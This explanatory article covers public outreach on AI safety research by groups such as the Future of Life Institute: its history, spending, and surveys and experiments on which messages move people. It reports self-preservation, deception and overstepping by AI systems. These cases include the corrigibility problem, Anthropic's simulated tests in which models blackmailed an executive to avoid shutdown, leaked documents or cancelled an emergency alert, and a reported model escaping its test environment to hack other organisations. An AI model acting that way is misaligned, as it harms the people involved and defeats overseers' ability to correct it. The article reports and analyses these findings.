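# Bringing AI safety research to the public: summaries, podcasts and campaigns by advocacy organisations

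## What this outreach is and how it developed

Technical safety researchers study how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to detect when they do not. They write mostly for one another, in conference papers and long online posts. Since the mid-2010s, some non-profit organisations have tried to bring this research, and warnings based on it, to the public. These organisations write summaries, interview researchers, produce films and circulate open letters. Since 2025, some have also paid video-makers and bought advertising. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014, has done all of these things.

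One example of the research is the problem of correction. Suppose engineers give a capable system a goal, then find that they specified it badly and want to change it. A system that picks its actions by how well they serve its present goal has a reason to block the change, even without fear or malice, because it would stop pursuing that goal afterwards. Researchers call a system without that incentive "corrigible", and some of them build small mathematical models to find out how one could work. FLI funded this sort of work in its first round of grants, and FLI's *2015 Grant Program* includes one team's plan to improve its "toy models of a corrigible agent". Researchers have since looked for similar resistance in real systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* recounts an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a chatbot suggested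 it could resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown.

Little AI safety research reaches the public unaided, partly because of its vocabulary. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who founded the non-profit Palisade Research, told an audience of video-makers in 2026 that ordinary people do not talk about "recursive self-improvement" or "mesa-optimizers", and that "no one will understand you" if you do. The field has also habitually given more weight to long blog posts and closed-door meetings than to newspapers and television, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an essay Transformer published in spring 2026. Much of the research also concerns failures that have not yet happened outside a laboratory, so reporters have no event to build a story around. Ladish thinks there are now plenty of findings but few people to translate them for the public.

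### Explaining, warning and asking

Organisations use outreach to explain findings, warn of dangers or ask for policies. They often do all three in one product, but each needs a different kind of support.

The 2015 grant pages explain the funded research. The team working on correction put a plain account of its project above the technical abstract. It compared its search for formal foundations to the rocket equation, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived in 1903, long before anyone could fly a rocket to space. The account described a plan, since the results came later, and it used the term "corrigible agent", which is not everyday English. Still, a researcher could check its accuracy against the work.

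In November 2017, FLI released *Slaughterbots*, a short film warning of a world in which lethal autonomous weapons have spread. To decide whether to believe it, viewers have to judge a forecast about technology, armies and terrorists that no single paper can settle. The weapons in the film do what their owners want, so the danger differs from the one that most technical safety research addresses.

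In late 2025 FLI published a 30-word statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and strong public support for building it. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* prints the statement with remarks by its signatories, who did not all read it in quite the same way. One of them, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote that it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Whether to sign depends on values and politics as well as on evidence. A person can accept the blackmail experiment and still oppose a prohibition, or favour a prohibition because of concern about jobs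 without having heard of the experiment.

The aims overlap in practice. *Slaughterbots* was a warning, but FLI also used it to campaign for a treaty by having it shown at a United Nations weapons meeting in Geneva the month it was released.

### FLI from 2014 to 2026

Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark founded FLI, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*. Tallinn had helped to create Skype, and Aguirre is a theoretical physicist. FLI's *Our history* begins with the launch, which they held at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2014. At first FLI had only volunteers, coordinated by Krakovna, according to its *About us*. Aguirre later told the podcast host Daniel Filan that in the early days human-level AI seemed decades away and the subject "pleasantly abstract".

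FLI's founders addressed researchers before they addressed the public. In January 2015 they brought AI builders together with economists, lawyers and ethicists in Puerto Rico, and published an open letter calling for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". The signatories included DeepMind's founders and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. The entrepreneur Elon Musk, impressed by the agreement, committed $10 million. On 1 July 2015 FLI announced that 37 research teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants, would share about $7 million from Musk and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reproduces the announcement, which describes several projects in a line each, including one to make AI systems "explain their decisions to humans". Tegmark used the release of a new *Terminator*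 film that week to say that the killer-robot story "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

FLI now had research of its own to talk about. FLI's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) reported that Tegmark and two grant recipients, Manuela Veloso and Thomas Dietterich, had discussed it on American public radio. The same issue promoted a letter calling for a global ban on offensive autonomous weapons, so in its second summer FLI was both explaining research and asking for policy. It also started a podcast that year. FLI's *AI Researcher Profile* archive holds 17 written portraits dated 30 September 2016, of people such as Russell, Dietterich and Paul Christiano. A second grant round followed in July 2018. In a post that month by the Future of Life Institute (2018), Krakovna credited the first round with supporting more than 40 papers. Between 2018 and 2020 the institute also ran a separate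 podcast series on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The Future of Life Institute counts 29 episodes in this series and more than 200 in total.

Film reached far more people than any of this. FLI released a sequel to *Slaughterbots* in December 2021 and two more films in the summer of 2023. One simulated a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. The other, *Artificial Escalation*, showed AI drawing the United States and China into a nuclear disaster, and FLI's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) praises its "compelling storytelling". Viewing figures for the two *Slaughterbots* films are uncertain. FLI claims over 100 million views for the first film alone in its timeline, while its *Communications* claims more than 75 million for both together. Both figures come from FLI, and the lower one may be older.

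Aguirre dates FLI's turn towards advocacy to March 2023, when it published a letter asking for a pause on training the largest AI systems. FLI had already taken positions on nuclear and autonomous weapons, but he told Filan that those were "less directly contrary to the aims of the major companies". According to FLI's *2024 Annual Report* (2026), its Superintelligence Imagined contest, open to the public from May to August 2024, drew more than 180 videos, games, graphic novels and stories for a general audience and paid $70,000 in prizes.

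Mass campaigning began in 2025. That year the Future of Life Institute (FLI) started funding video creators, then gathered signatures for the superintelligence statement from people including Prince Harry, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. In February 2026 it opened an $8 million American advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human". The advertisements mention children, teachers and "hands that built this country", and the scripts quoted in *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) contain no research findings. In March FLI joined the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). By September Aguirre was warning, in Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026), that machines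 could end up running civilisation. A television station in Tallahassee, Florida, carried the report on its website. FLI's website now has the slogan "Fighting for a human future".

### Staff and money

FLI's annual report for 2024 lists 22 staff besides Aguirre and the rest of the board. In 2026, FLI's *Our people* lists 37 besides Aguirre. Twenty of them work on policy and six on communications, up from five in 2024. The new posts include a labour organiser and a liaison to American churches.

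Spending rose much faster than headcount, from $17.4 million in 2024 to $46.2 million in 2025. The 2025 column below comes from audited accounts in FLI's *Finances*, and the 2024 column comes from rounded, unaudited shares in an earlier edition of the same page.

| Spending | 2024, share of about $17 million | 2025, amount | 2025, share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to other organisations | 49% | $26,724,000 | 58% |
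| Contractors and professional fees | 13% | $6,457,000 | 14% |
| Media and outreach | 11% | $5,795,000 | 13% |
| Personnel | 20% | $5,019,000 | 11% |
| Events and travel | 5% | $1,722,000 | 4% |
| Office and other | 2% | $475,000 | 1% |

FLI's spending on media and outreach roughly tripled but hardly changed as a share of its total spending. The $8 million advertising campaign of 2026 is larger than FLI's entire media and outreach spending in 2025. That category also understates what FLI spends on reaching the public, because some of its grants pay for outreach by others. In 2024 these included $250,000 for Encode, a youth group that mobilises policymakers and the public, and $150,000 for the Tarbell programme, which funds reporting on AI.

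Nearly all the money traces back to a large unconditional donation from the computer programmer Vitalik Buterin in 2021. Part of that donation serves as an endowment. FLI puts its 2024 income at about $85,000, but ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which draws on tax filings, shows revenue of $21.3 million for that year and total assets of $6.35 million. An organisation with assets of that size could not have spent $46 million the next year from its own reserves. Most likely, a separate legal body holds the endowment and its transfers count as revenue for tax purposes, though this is an inference.

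FLI refuses money from AI companies, and names Musk's SpaceXAI among them, although Musk funded its first grants. Tallinn, an FLI board member and donor, was also an early investor in Anthropic. In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, FLI denies any affiliation with effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative reasoning to decide how to do good and that steered much early money and talent into AI safety.

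### Other organisations

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is an American non-profit that works to reduce what it calls societal-scale risks from AI. In October 2026 it supported a campaign in which online creators asked their followers to back a global slowdown in AI development.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is older than FLI. It began as the Singularity Institute, which aimed to create friendly AI, and *Timeline of AI safety* traces its shift towards reducing the risk of unfriendly AI. MIRI did mathematical research for years, partly funded by a 2015 FLI grant, and now also campaigns against superintelligence. The forum commenter rcc (2026) complained in *rcc's Shortform* that MIRI's latest advertisement asserts the danger without defining superintelligence or arguing the case.

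ControlAI, a British non-profit led by Andrea Miotti, wants governments to prohibit superintelligent AI and sponsors videos by established creators. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* opens with a comparison to nuclear war. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans, studies what people think about AI and how to reach them. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity with roots in effective altruism, runs a long-form interview podcast and makes videos about AI. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group, started in 2021 to inform public debate, at first by placing opinion articles in national newspapers.

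### From elites to the public

The Dutch group was an exception. For about a decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on non-profits and grants that urged elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes the result as a pipeline of people into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the American government.

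There were reasons for this besides snobbery, and the Transformer essay sets out several of them, though it argues for a broad movement. The public does not draft policy, and a small group with access to the people who do could work faster without involving the public. Publicity might also start a race if companies or governments heard about superintelligence and decided to build it first. That worry had some basis, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) spread concern about AI risk widely and also helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI. Others expected that if they took up issues such as jobs or surveillance, legislators would leave extinction risk out of the bill. Many effective altruists also distrusted journalists, who might misquote them or distort their work to fit a story.

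The argument about a race has lost most of its force, since leading companies now say openly that they mean to build superintelligence. Silence also does harm, because politicians respond to what they think voters want. Transformer argues that the field's reserve left the public debate to industry lobbyists, populists and a few radicalised individuals. Leading the Future, a network of political funds that opposes strict AI rules, has reported raising more than $75 million. In a survey of 17 prominent safety experts two years before the Transformer essay, the main complaints were already that the field argued too theoretically and was too insular.

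Supporters of going public also thought the timing was right. Miotti describes a "massive awareness gap", and Ben Cumming, FLI's communications director, says AI is the only issue on which Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders are "fighting for the same thing". The evidence of demand for the movement's central message is weaker. Seismic found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, and a "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. This could mean that the public still needs to be made aware of the risk, or that most people have considered it and care about something else.

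Public outreach on AI risk has drawn several criticisms. The Inquirer reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species, although it cites no survey. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a non-profit concerned with fairness and accountability, says that money on both sides has polarised policymakers and drawn attention away from civil rights. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 10 April 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". Transformer argued instead that the movement had raised the alarm before building a coalition that could turn fear into political action.

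The change is also less complete than either camp suggests. FLI still employs more than three times as many people on policy as on communications, and it was already making films for mass audiences in 2017. The attempt to win a mass audience for the case against superintelligence is newer, and it has changed the message. Videos that safety groups pay for do not always mention catastrophe, and in its answers to common questions FLI now mentions harm to children and lost jobs before "uncontrollable superintelligence".

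## Choosing the audience and the message

Before writing a script, an outreach team has to decide whom to address, what those people should know or do afterwards, and what to tell them first. Researchers call this last choice framing. A message can open with human extinction, a harm people already see around them, or a research finding such as the blackmail experiment.

A campaign's request determines how much its audience has to believe. In July and August 2026, the American opinion-research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who used a dial to rate a script on AI risk moment by moment. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that participants in the first round supported six policies whether or not they feared a future catastrophe. These were government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident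 reports, a "kill switch", tighter export controls on chips, state laws if Congress does nothing, and more local say over data centres. A campaign for incident reports could leave out extinction and lose little support. The six policies did not include a ban on superintelligence, which is harder to justify by lost jobs alone.

An organisation that only wants to inform people clearly has room to do so. In an American survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under half of adults could accurately judge AI's ability to deceive humans, and fewer still could judge its ability to resist being shut down.

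### Finding people who will act

A small team can brief legislators one at a time, but a mass audience exerts pressure through votes, petitions and letters, so its members have to care about AI more than about competing issues. The priority people give an issue is called its salience. Salience differs from agreement, because most people may want AI rules and still vote on the price of food. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that when salience is low, lobbyists and officials decide the policy. Its authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations.

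In June 2025 Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. AI ranked higher in a differently worded poll of 15 countries a year later, in which just over a third of respondents placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration (GZERO Media, 2026).

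The Seismic Foundation found much more worry when it asked about AI in connection with another issue. Sixty per cent were concerned about its effect on human relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, and 69% of parents worried that a child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. In the press release for the survey, *On the Razor's Edge*, Seismic concludes that people expect AI to make almost everything they care about worse. The Swedish think tank Futurion (2026) found that Swedes were even gloomier. They worried more about unemployment than people in any of Seismic's five countries, though they expected AI to improve health care.

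Trippenbach and colleagues interpret these answers as part of a wider grievance, in which people who already think the system works against them see AI as another part of that system. American polling is consistent with this interpretation. According to Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), voters see AI and the cost of living as one threat.

To decide whom to address, Seismic's analysts asked 15 questions, each a slider between two opposed statements. They combined answers that tended to go together into a few scales and used these to sort respondents into 20 clusters. They kept five clusters whose members worried about AI and tended to take civic action, and Trippenbach and colleagues recommend addressing two of them. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people across the five countries, use AI eagerly, often hold mid-level office jobs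 and are twice as likely as average to think AI could soon do almost all of their work. "World Guardians", about 31 million, are older and better off. They feel safer in their jobs but worry about AI in warfare and politics, and 60% want more regulation.

The paper calls both groups "particularly receptive" to messages about everyday harms. The analysts picked them because they already worry and sign petitions. That makes them sensible targets, but it does not show that a message about jobs would move them more than one about extinction.

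### The Seismic message test

Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages directly in an online survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages of similar length, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

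The method is best-worst scaling, also known as MaxDiff. It avoids a weakness of ordinary ratings, where respondents can give everything eight out of ten. Suppose that 100 people see the same four slogans once each and choose as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Slogan about | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Score: (best − worst) ÷ times shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +0.30 |
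| Children | 35 | 15 | +0.20 |
| Weapons | 15 | 25 | −0.10 |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −0.40 |

If someone picks children as the best of four messages and extinction as the worst, those two clicks show their preference in five of the six possible pairings, all except jobs against weapons. In the real test each message appeared about 3,500 times, enough to distinguish messages that a simple ranking would not clearly separate.

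The scores in the example add up to zero because people pick one best and one worst slogan in each question, so some slogan always has to score below zero. The table would look the same whether all 100 people or none of them would have signed a petition after reading any of the slogans.

In the October survey, jobs scored highest, followed by children. Scores for the three messages about children also varied least, so wording made little difference to that theme. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. The abstract's claim that existential risk was the lowest theme "across all demographics" overstates the result. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

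Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message can greatly lower a theme's average. Mental health scored poorly largely because of the message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme averaged about zero. Trippenbach and colleagues believe the choice of theme mattered more than the wording, but three messages are a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction.

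Survey results also depend on which concerns people are asked about. When Clearer Thinking, which runs online psychology studies, asked people to rate 16 concerns about AI, they rated misinformation, scams and authoritarian control highest, none of which was among Seismic's six themes.

A more serious limitation for anyone planning a film or a long article is that the respondents read only slogans. Nobody explained to them why a capable system might resist correction, or showed them an experiment in which one did, so the survey cannot show how a full explanation would affect them. It also recorded only guesses about which slogan would be most likely to prompt petitions or letters, not how many were signed or sent. In focus groups run by the same researchers, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning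 theme may therefore be better at worrying people than at getting them to act.

### Why extinction might score badly

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations, all borrowed from other fields, and concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these apply to AI.

Terror management theory holds that people who are reminded of their own death defend themselves by clinging to their existing beliefs and dismissing the message. This fits poorly with the rest of the paper. Focus group participants kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides the press had linked to chatbots, and messages about children did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also remind people of death, did better than messages about inequality.

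Grand claims about AI's benefits can also be less persuasive than modest ones. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), by the consultancy Teneo, tested arguments in favour of AI in a randomised British survey of 2,004 adults. A promise of shorter waiting times in the health service persuaded people more than visions of a transformed society.

Disbelief would explain the low score at least as well as avoidance would. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, which covers five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, found that people consider preventing extinction a priority for society and would devote far more resources to it. But they think extinction is unlikely. The median American put the chance this century at 5%.

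The next explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. Psychologists have found this error even in educated people who know about it, and it could make a story about AI systems rapidly improving their own successors seem absurd. But Noah Wilson, who ran a pilot study of a three-minute explainer on superintelligence, cites survey results that suggest a different gap in understanding. Sixty-seven per cent of people thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than humans, yet 72% worried little or not at all about the risks. Many of them had accepted where the growth leads but did not see why it would be dangerous, so a lesson on compounding would not help them much.

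The self-reference effect has better support. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and almost everyone has a job, a child or a relationship to think of. Still, respondents without children ranked the theme of children second, and the World Guardians worry about AI even though they feel fairly secure themselves. People may also remember a message without acting on it.

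Personal experience can matter less than the theory suggests. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv randomly assigned more than 1,500 workers to a human manager or an "AI boss", then surveyed them weeks later. Working for the algorithm had little effect on their views about AI in government decisions, but factual information changed those views significantly. Government use of AI is a different subject from extinction risk, but the result is encouraging for anyone who wants to lead with research.

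### Message experiments in 2026

Social Change Lab, a group that studies social movements, set out to measure action more directly. In its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the group warned that without such experiments advocates would still lack evidence about which strategies are effective. In March 2026 it ran a preregistered randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about AI harms and then answered questions about their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum essay by a technology founder new to AI safety, reports that environmental harm scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

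Extinction came last again, this time in another country and among people who had read more than a slogan, so the Seismic result is less likely to be an accident of wording. Jobs scored well below the environment, a theme that Seismic had not tested. The index seems to set the top harm at 100, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention, but that overall figure does not show which text produced the signatures.

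The essay also compares two real campaigns. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest yet, a march through London. A petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The numbers do not measure the same thing, because marching takes far more effort than signing a petition. The town's residents also had a specific decision to oppose and a local body that could reverse it.

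In Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass* study, respondents rated five policy messages in real time. The strongest ones named who was responsible, what choice they were making, what was at stake and what should be done, which suggests that this kind of detail helps.

The Engagious focus groups came closest to testing whether a message can lead people from present harms to catastrophic risk. The first script moved from jobs, children and privacy to catastrophic risk, and cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between rounds, details emerged of an incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had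 not heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks that had sounded like conjecture now seemed plausible to them.

Engagious gives no sample size, and the incident may not account for the whole difference, because Engagious also changed the second script to acknowledge that the risks sounded like science fiction and to replace the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with one that AI is dehumanising. Still, the incident succeeded with conservatives where the authority of famous executives had failed. It also involves a system that deceives people and gets around the limits they set for it, which is close to the subject of technical safety research. An outreach team with a well-documented finding of this kind may not have to choose between abstract risks and everyday concerns. But Engagious reports no script that opened with the incident, so it is unclear whether the talk of jobs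 and children had to come first.

### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

Some critics want less talk of extinction for a different reason. They think it draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* discusses. Others add that the distraction suits technology companies, which would rather discuss hypothetical machines than biased products.

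Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024: one with 3,000 Americans, one with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and one with 4,800 Americans. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

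Participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows the average change among people who read the existential-risk headlines. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests some differences will appear meaningful by chance. The p-values in the last column are adjusted for this, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

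| Judgement | Experiment and scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential risks | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate risks | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks are likely | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
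| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks would have a large impact | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about extinction made people somewhat more willing to believe that AI could cause it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about anything else. The exception is a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, the largest change in the table. Critics had predicted a drop, and this one narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not appear in the larger third experiment, so chance is the more likely explanation, but the paper's unqualified title does not reflect it. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that talk of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at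 the expense of alertness to present problems".

Participants answered after seeing a few headlines in a single sitting. The experiments do not test the objection as it applies to institutions. A legislature has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget, so either could neglect present harms even if no voter worried about them any less.

Hoes and Gilardi also found that, in every group, people rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones and about equal in impact. This agrees with the extinction studies. The public accepts that an existential catastrophe would be terrible but doubts that it will happen. An advocate's main task would then be to explain how one could plausibly happen, which takes more space than a slogan allows.

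### Stating the extinction claim outright

MIRI and ControlAI put extinction first in their messaging. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Trippenbach and colleagues single out its title as the kind of message most people will dismiss. The argument for leading with extinction is that if the danger is that developers will build something nobody can control, retraining schemes and age limits do not address it, and only people who understand the danger will keep asking for a measure that does.

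Soares has some evidence for the effect of a full argument. In March 2026 he spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for another 35 and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed an anonymous survey before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 left it unchanged.

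Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. If reminders of death made people recoil, some of this group should have lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it, which is too few to mean much.

The participants had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median estimate was already in the 40–60% range. About half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the comparison. There was no control group, some participants may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and the speaker co-wrote the study. The results show that a long explanation can slightly change interested people's views on the day, but they are not evidence of how people respond to a 30-second advertisement between two other videos.

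ControlAI has used the extinction argument with a different audience. Its three-person team persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians, from several parties, to back AI safety measures in public, a success acknowledged even in the essay against leading with extinction. A private briefing leaves time to explain the steps that a slogan omits, and a legislator's job includes preparing for unlikely disasters. It is unclear how the same politicians would have responded to a briefing about jobs, but the team's success is evidence against applying a ranking of slogans for the general public to every audience.

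Campaigns that lead with jobs or children, as FLI's 2026 advertisements do, risk winning support for the wrong policies. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will produce broad rules, much as separate worries about air, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy. They admit that it could produce only age restrictions or symbolic bans. They cite Britain's Online Safety Act as an encouraging precedent, because it grew out of anger over harm to children and has since expanded to cover chatbots and sexual deepfakes. But these additions still concern harms that online services do to their users, and the Act's history doesn't show that a child-safety law can grow into control over the development of dangerous systems.

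Hoes and Gilardi studied how extinction headlines affect concern about present harms, so their result does not settle this worry. An organisation that opens with jobs needs to know whether people who first get involved because of jobs later come to care about loss of control, or leave once somebody offers them a jobs policy. Researchers have not followed participants in the 2026 experiments long enough to find out.

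Some everyday harms are more closely related to AI safety research than others. Residents who oppose a data centre because of its water use get what they want if the developer moves it to the next county, but the move won't make the models trained there any safer. Parents alarmed by a chatbot might accept an age limit, but they might also ask why nobody tested the product before release. Independent testing, liability for developers and compulsory incident reports would serve both those parents and the researchers who study deception by AI models, so a campaign that opens with harm to children can ask for these measures without changing the subject.

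## Turning a technical paper into a public summary

A public summary is a short account of research for people without technical training. Its writer has to work out what a paper shows and under what conditions, then fit both into a page or a few minutes of video. The conditions are easy to leave out because most findings sound more striking without them.

Anthropic's blackmail experiment makes a good worked example, since reporters and video-makers have retold it often enough for their versions to be compared.

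### Finding the claim and the setting

The writer of a summary first has to find the claim that the experiment supports, which may be duller than the paper's most memorable detail. For example, Anthropic published a study in June 2025 that VentureBeat described at length. The researchers placed 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers in simulated companies, where each model could read company email and act on its own. In the best-known scenario, a model learned from the emails that it would be shut down at 5 p.m. and that an executive named Kyle Johnson was having an affair. Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote to Johnson that the board would receive proof of the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

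In the simulated experiment, models from several developers often did harm when they had a goal and the researchers left them no harmless way to pursue it. A writer who concludes from this that AI systems want to survive, or that they blackmail people, goes beyond what the experiment supports.

A wish to survive would explain only some of the results. All 16 models leaked confidential documents in at least some runs when the company's plans conflicted with their assigned goal, even though nobody was threatening to replace them. In another variation, the goals didn't conflict, but models still resorted to blackmail when they learned that a better model with the same goal would replace them. Either trigger was enough to cause harmful behaviour, so a summary that mentions only shutdown leaves out the effect of goal conflict.

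The writer also has to check which of two experiments a number comes from. A month earlier, Anthropic had published a test of a single model, Claude Opus 4. Fortune (2025) reported that the emails in that test concerned an engineer who was about to replace the model with another AI system. The testers had also told the model "to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals" (eWeek, *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced*).

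In *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, Fortune's report on the June study, Nolan (2025) conflates two test scenarios. She describes the one with the engineer and the instruction about long-term consequences, then says that other companies' models behaved similarly "in the same test". But the rates she gives come from the June scenario with Kyle Johnson.

### Giving the rate and its denominator

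A percentage needs a denominator, which here is the number of times the researchers ran one model through one version of a scenario. The table lists the figures that news reports and videos quote most often.

| Share of runs with blackmail | Model | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | Claude Opus 4 | May test, where the replacement shared the model's values |
| 96% | Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash | June test |
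| 80% | GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta | June test |
| 79% | DeepSeek-R1 | June test |
| 37% | Claude Opus 4 | June test, with an instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage |
| 55.1% | Claude Opus 4 | Runs in which the model concluded that the situation was real |
| 6.5% | Claude Opus 4 | Runs in which the model concluded that it was in a test |

The technology site Dataconomy mistook the blackmail rate of individual models for the share of models that chose blackmail. In the line under the headline of *Anthropic finds* (Çelebi, 2025), which is the line most people read, it states that "96% of top AI models" chose blackmail. That is impossible with 16 models, since 15 of them would be 94% and all of them 100%. The article itself correctly gives 96% as the rate for two particular models.

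Çelebi and Nolan also call DeepSeek-R1's 79% the lowest rate. A chart caption in VentureBeat's article gives a range of 65% to 96%, so at least one model scored lower. Reporters usually quote five of the 16 models, and a summary should say that the five are examples.

The last two rows of the table are easy to misuse. They come from a version in which the researchers asked the model to judge whether it was in a test. If every run fell into one of those two groups, the overall rate in that version was at most 55.1%. The 96% rate therefore came from a different condition, and a writer who puts the numbers side by side has to mention that difference.

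A model with a 96% blackmail rate may still have behaved badly in the other 4% of runs. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 emailed Johnson's wife instead of blackmailing him. It posed as an automated security system and falsely claimed that company policy required it to report misconduct.

### Saying what the authors do not claim

Anthropic's researchers wrote that "we forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that a real workplace would usually offer other options. This passage, which Nolan quotes, is the most important qualification in the study because the researchers measured the 96% rate after ruling out those other options. The rate is therefore weak evidence of how often an office assistant would threaten anyone.

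The researchers added that they had not seen such behaviour in real deployments. Benjamin Wright, a co-author, told VentureBeat that they had deliberately left out other safeguards, such as a person or a second program monitoring what the model did. In one scenario, which the researchers called "extremely contrived", an executive was trapped in a server room during an emergency, and most models cancelled the alert that would have brought help.

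A summary can also claim too little if it reports only the artificial setting and leaves out why the researchers ran the experiment. They took the similar behaviour of models from competing companies as a sign of "a more fundamental risk" in systems that act on their own.

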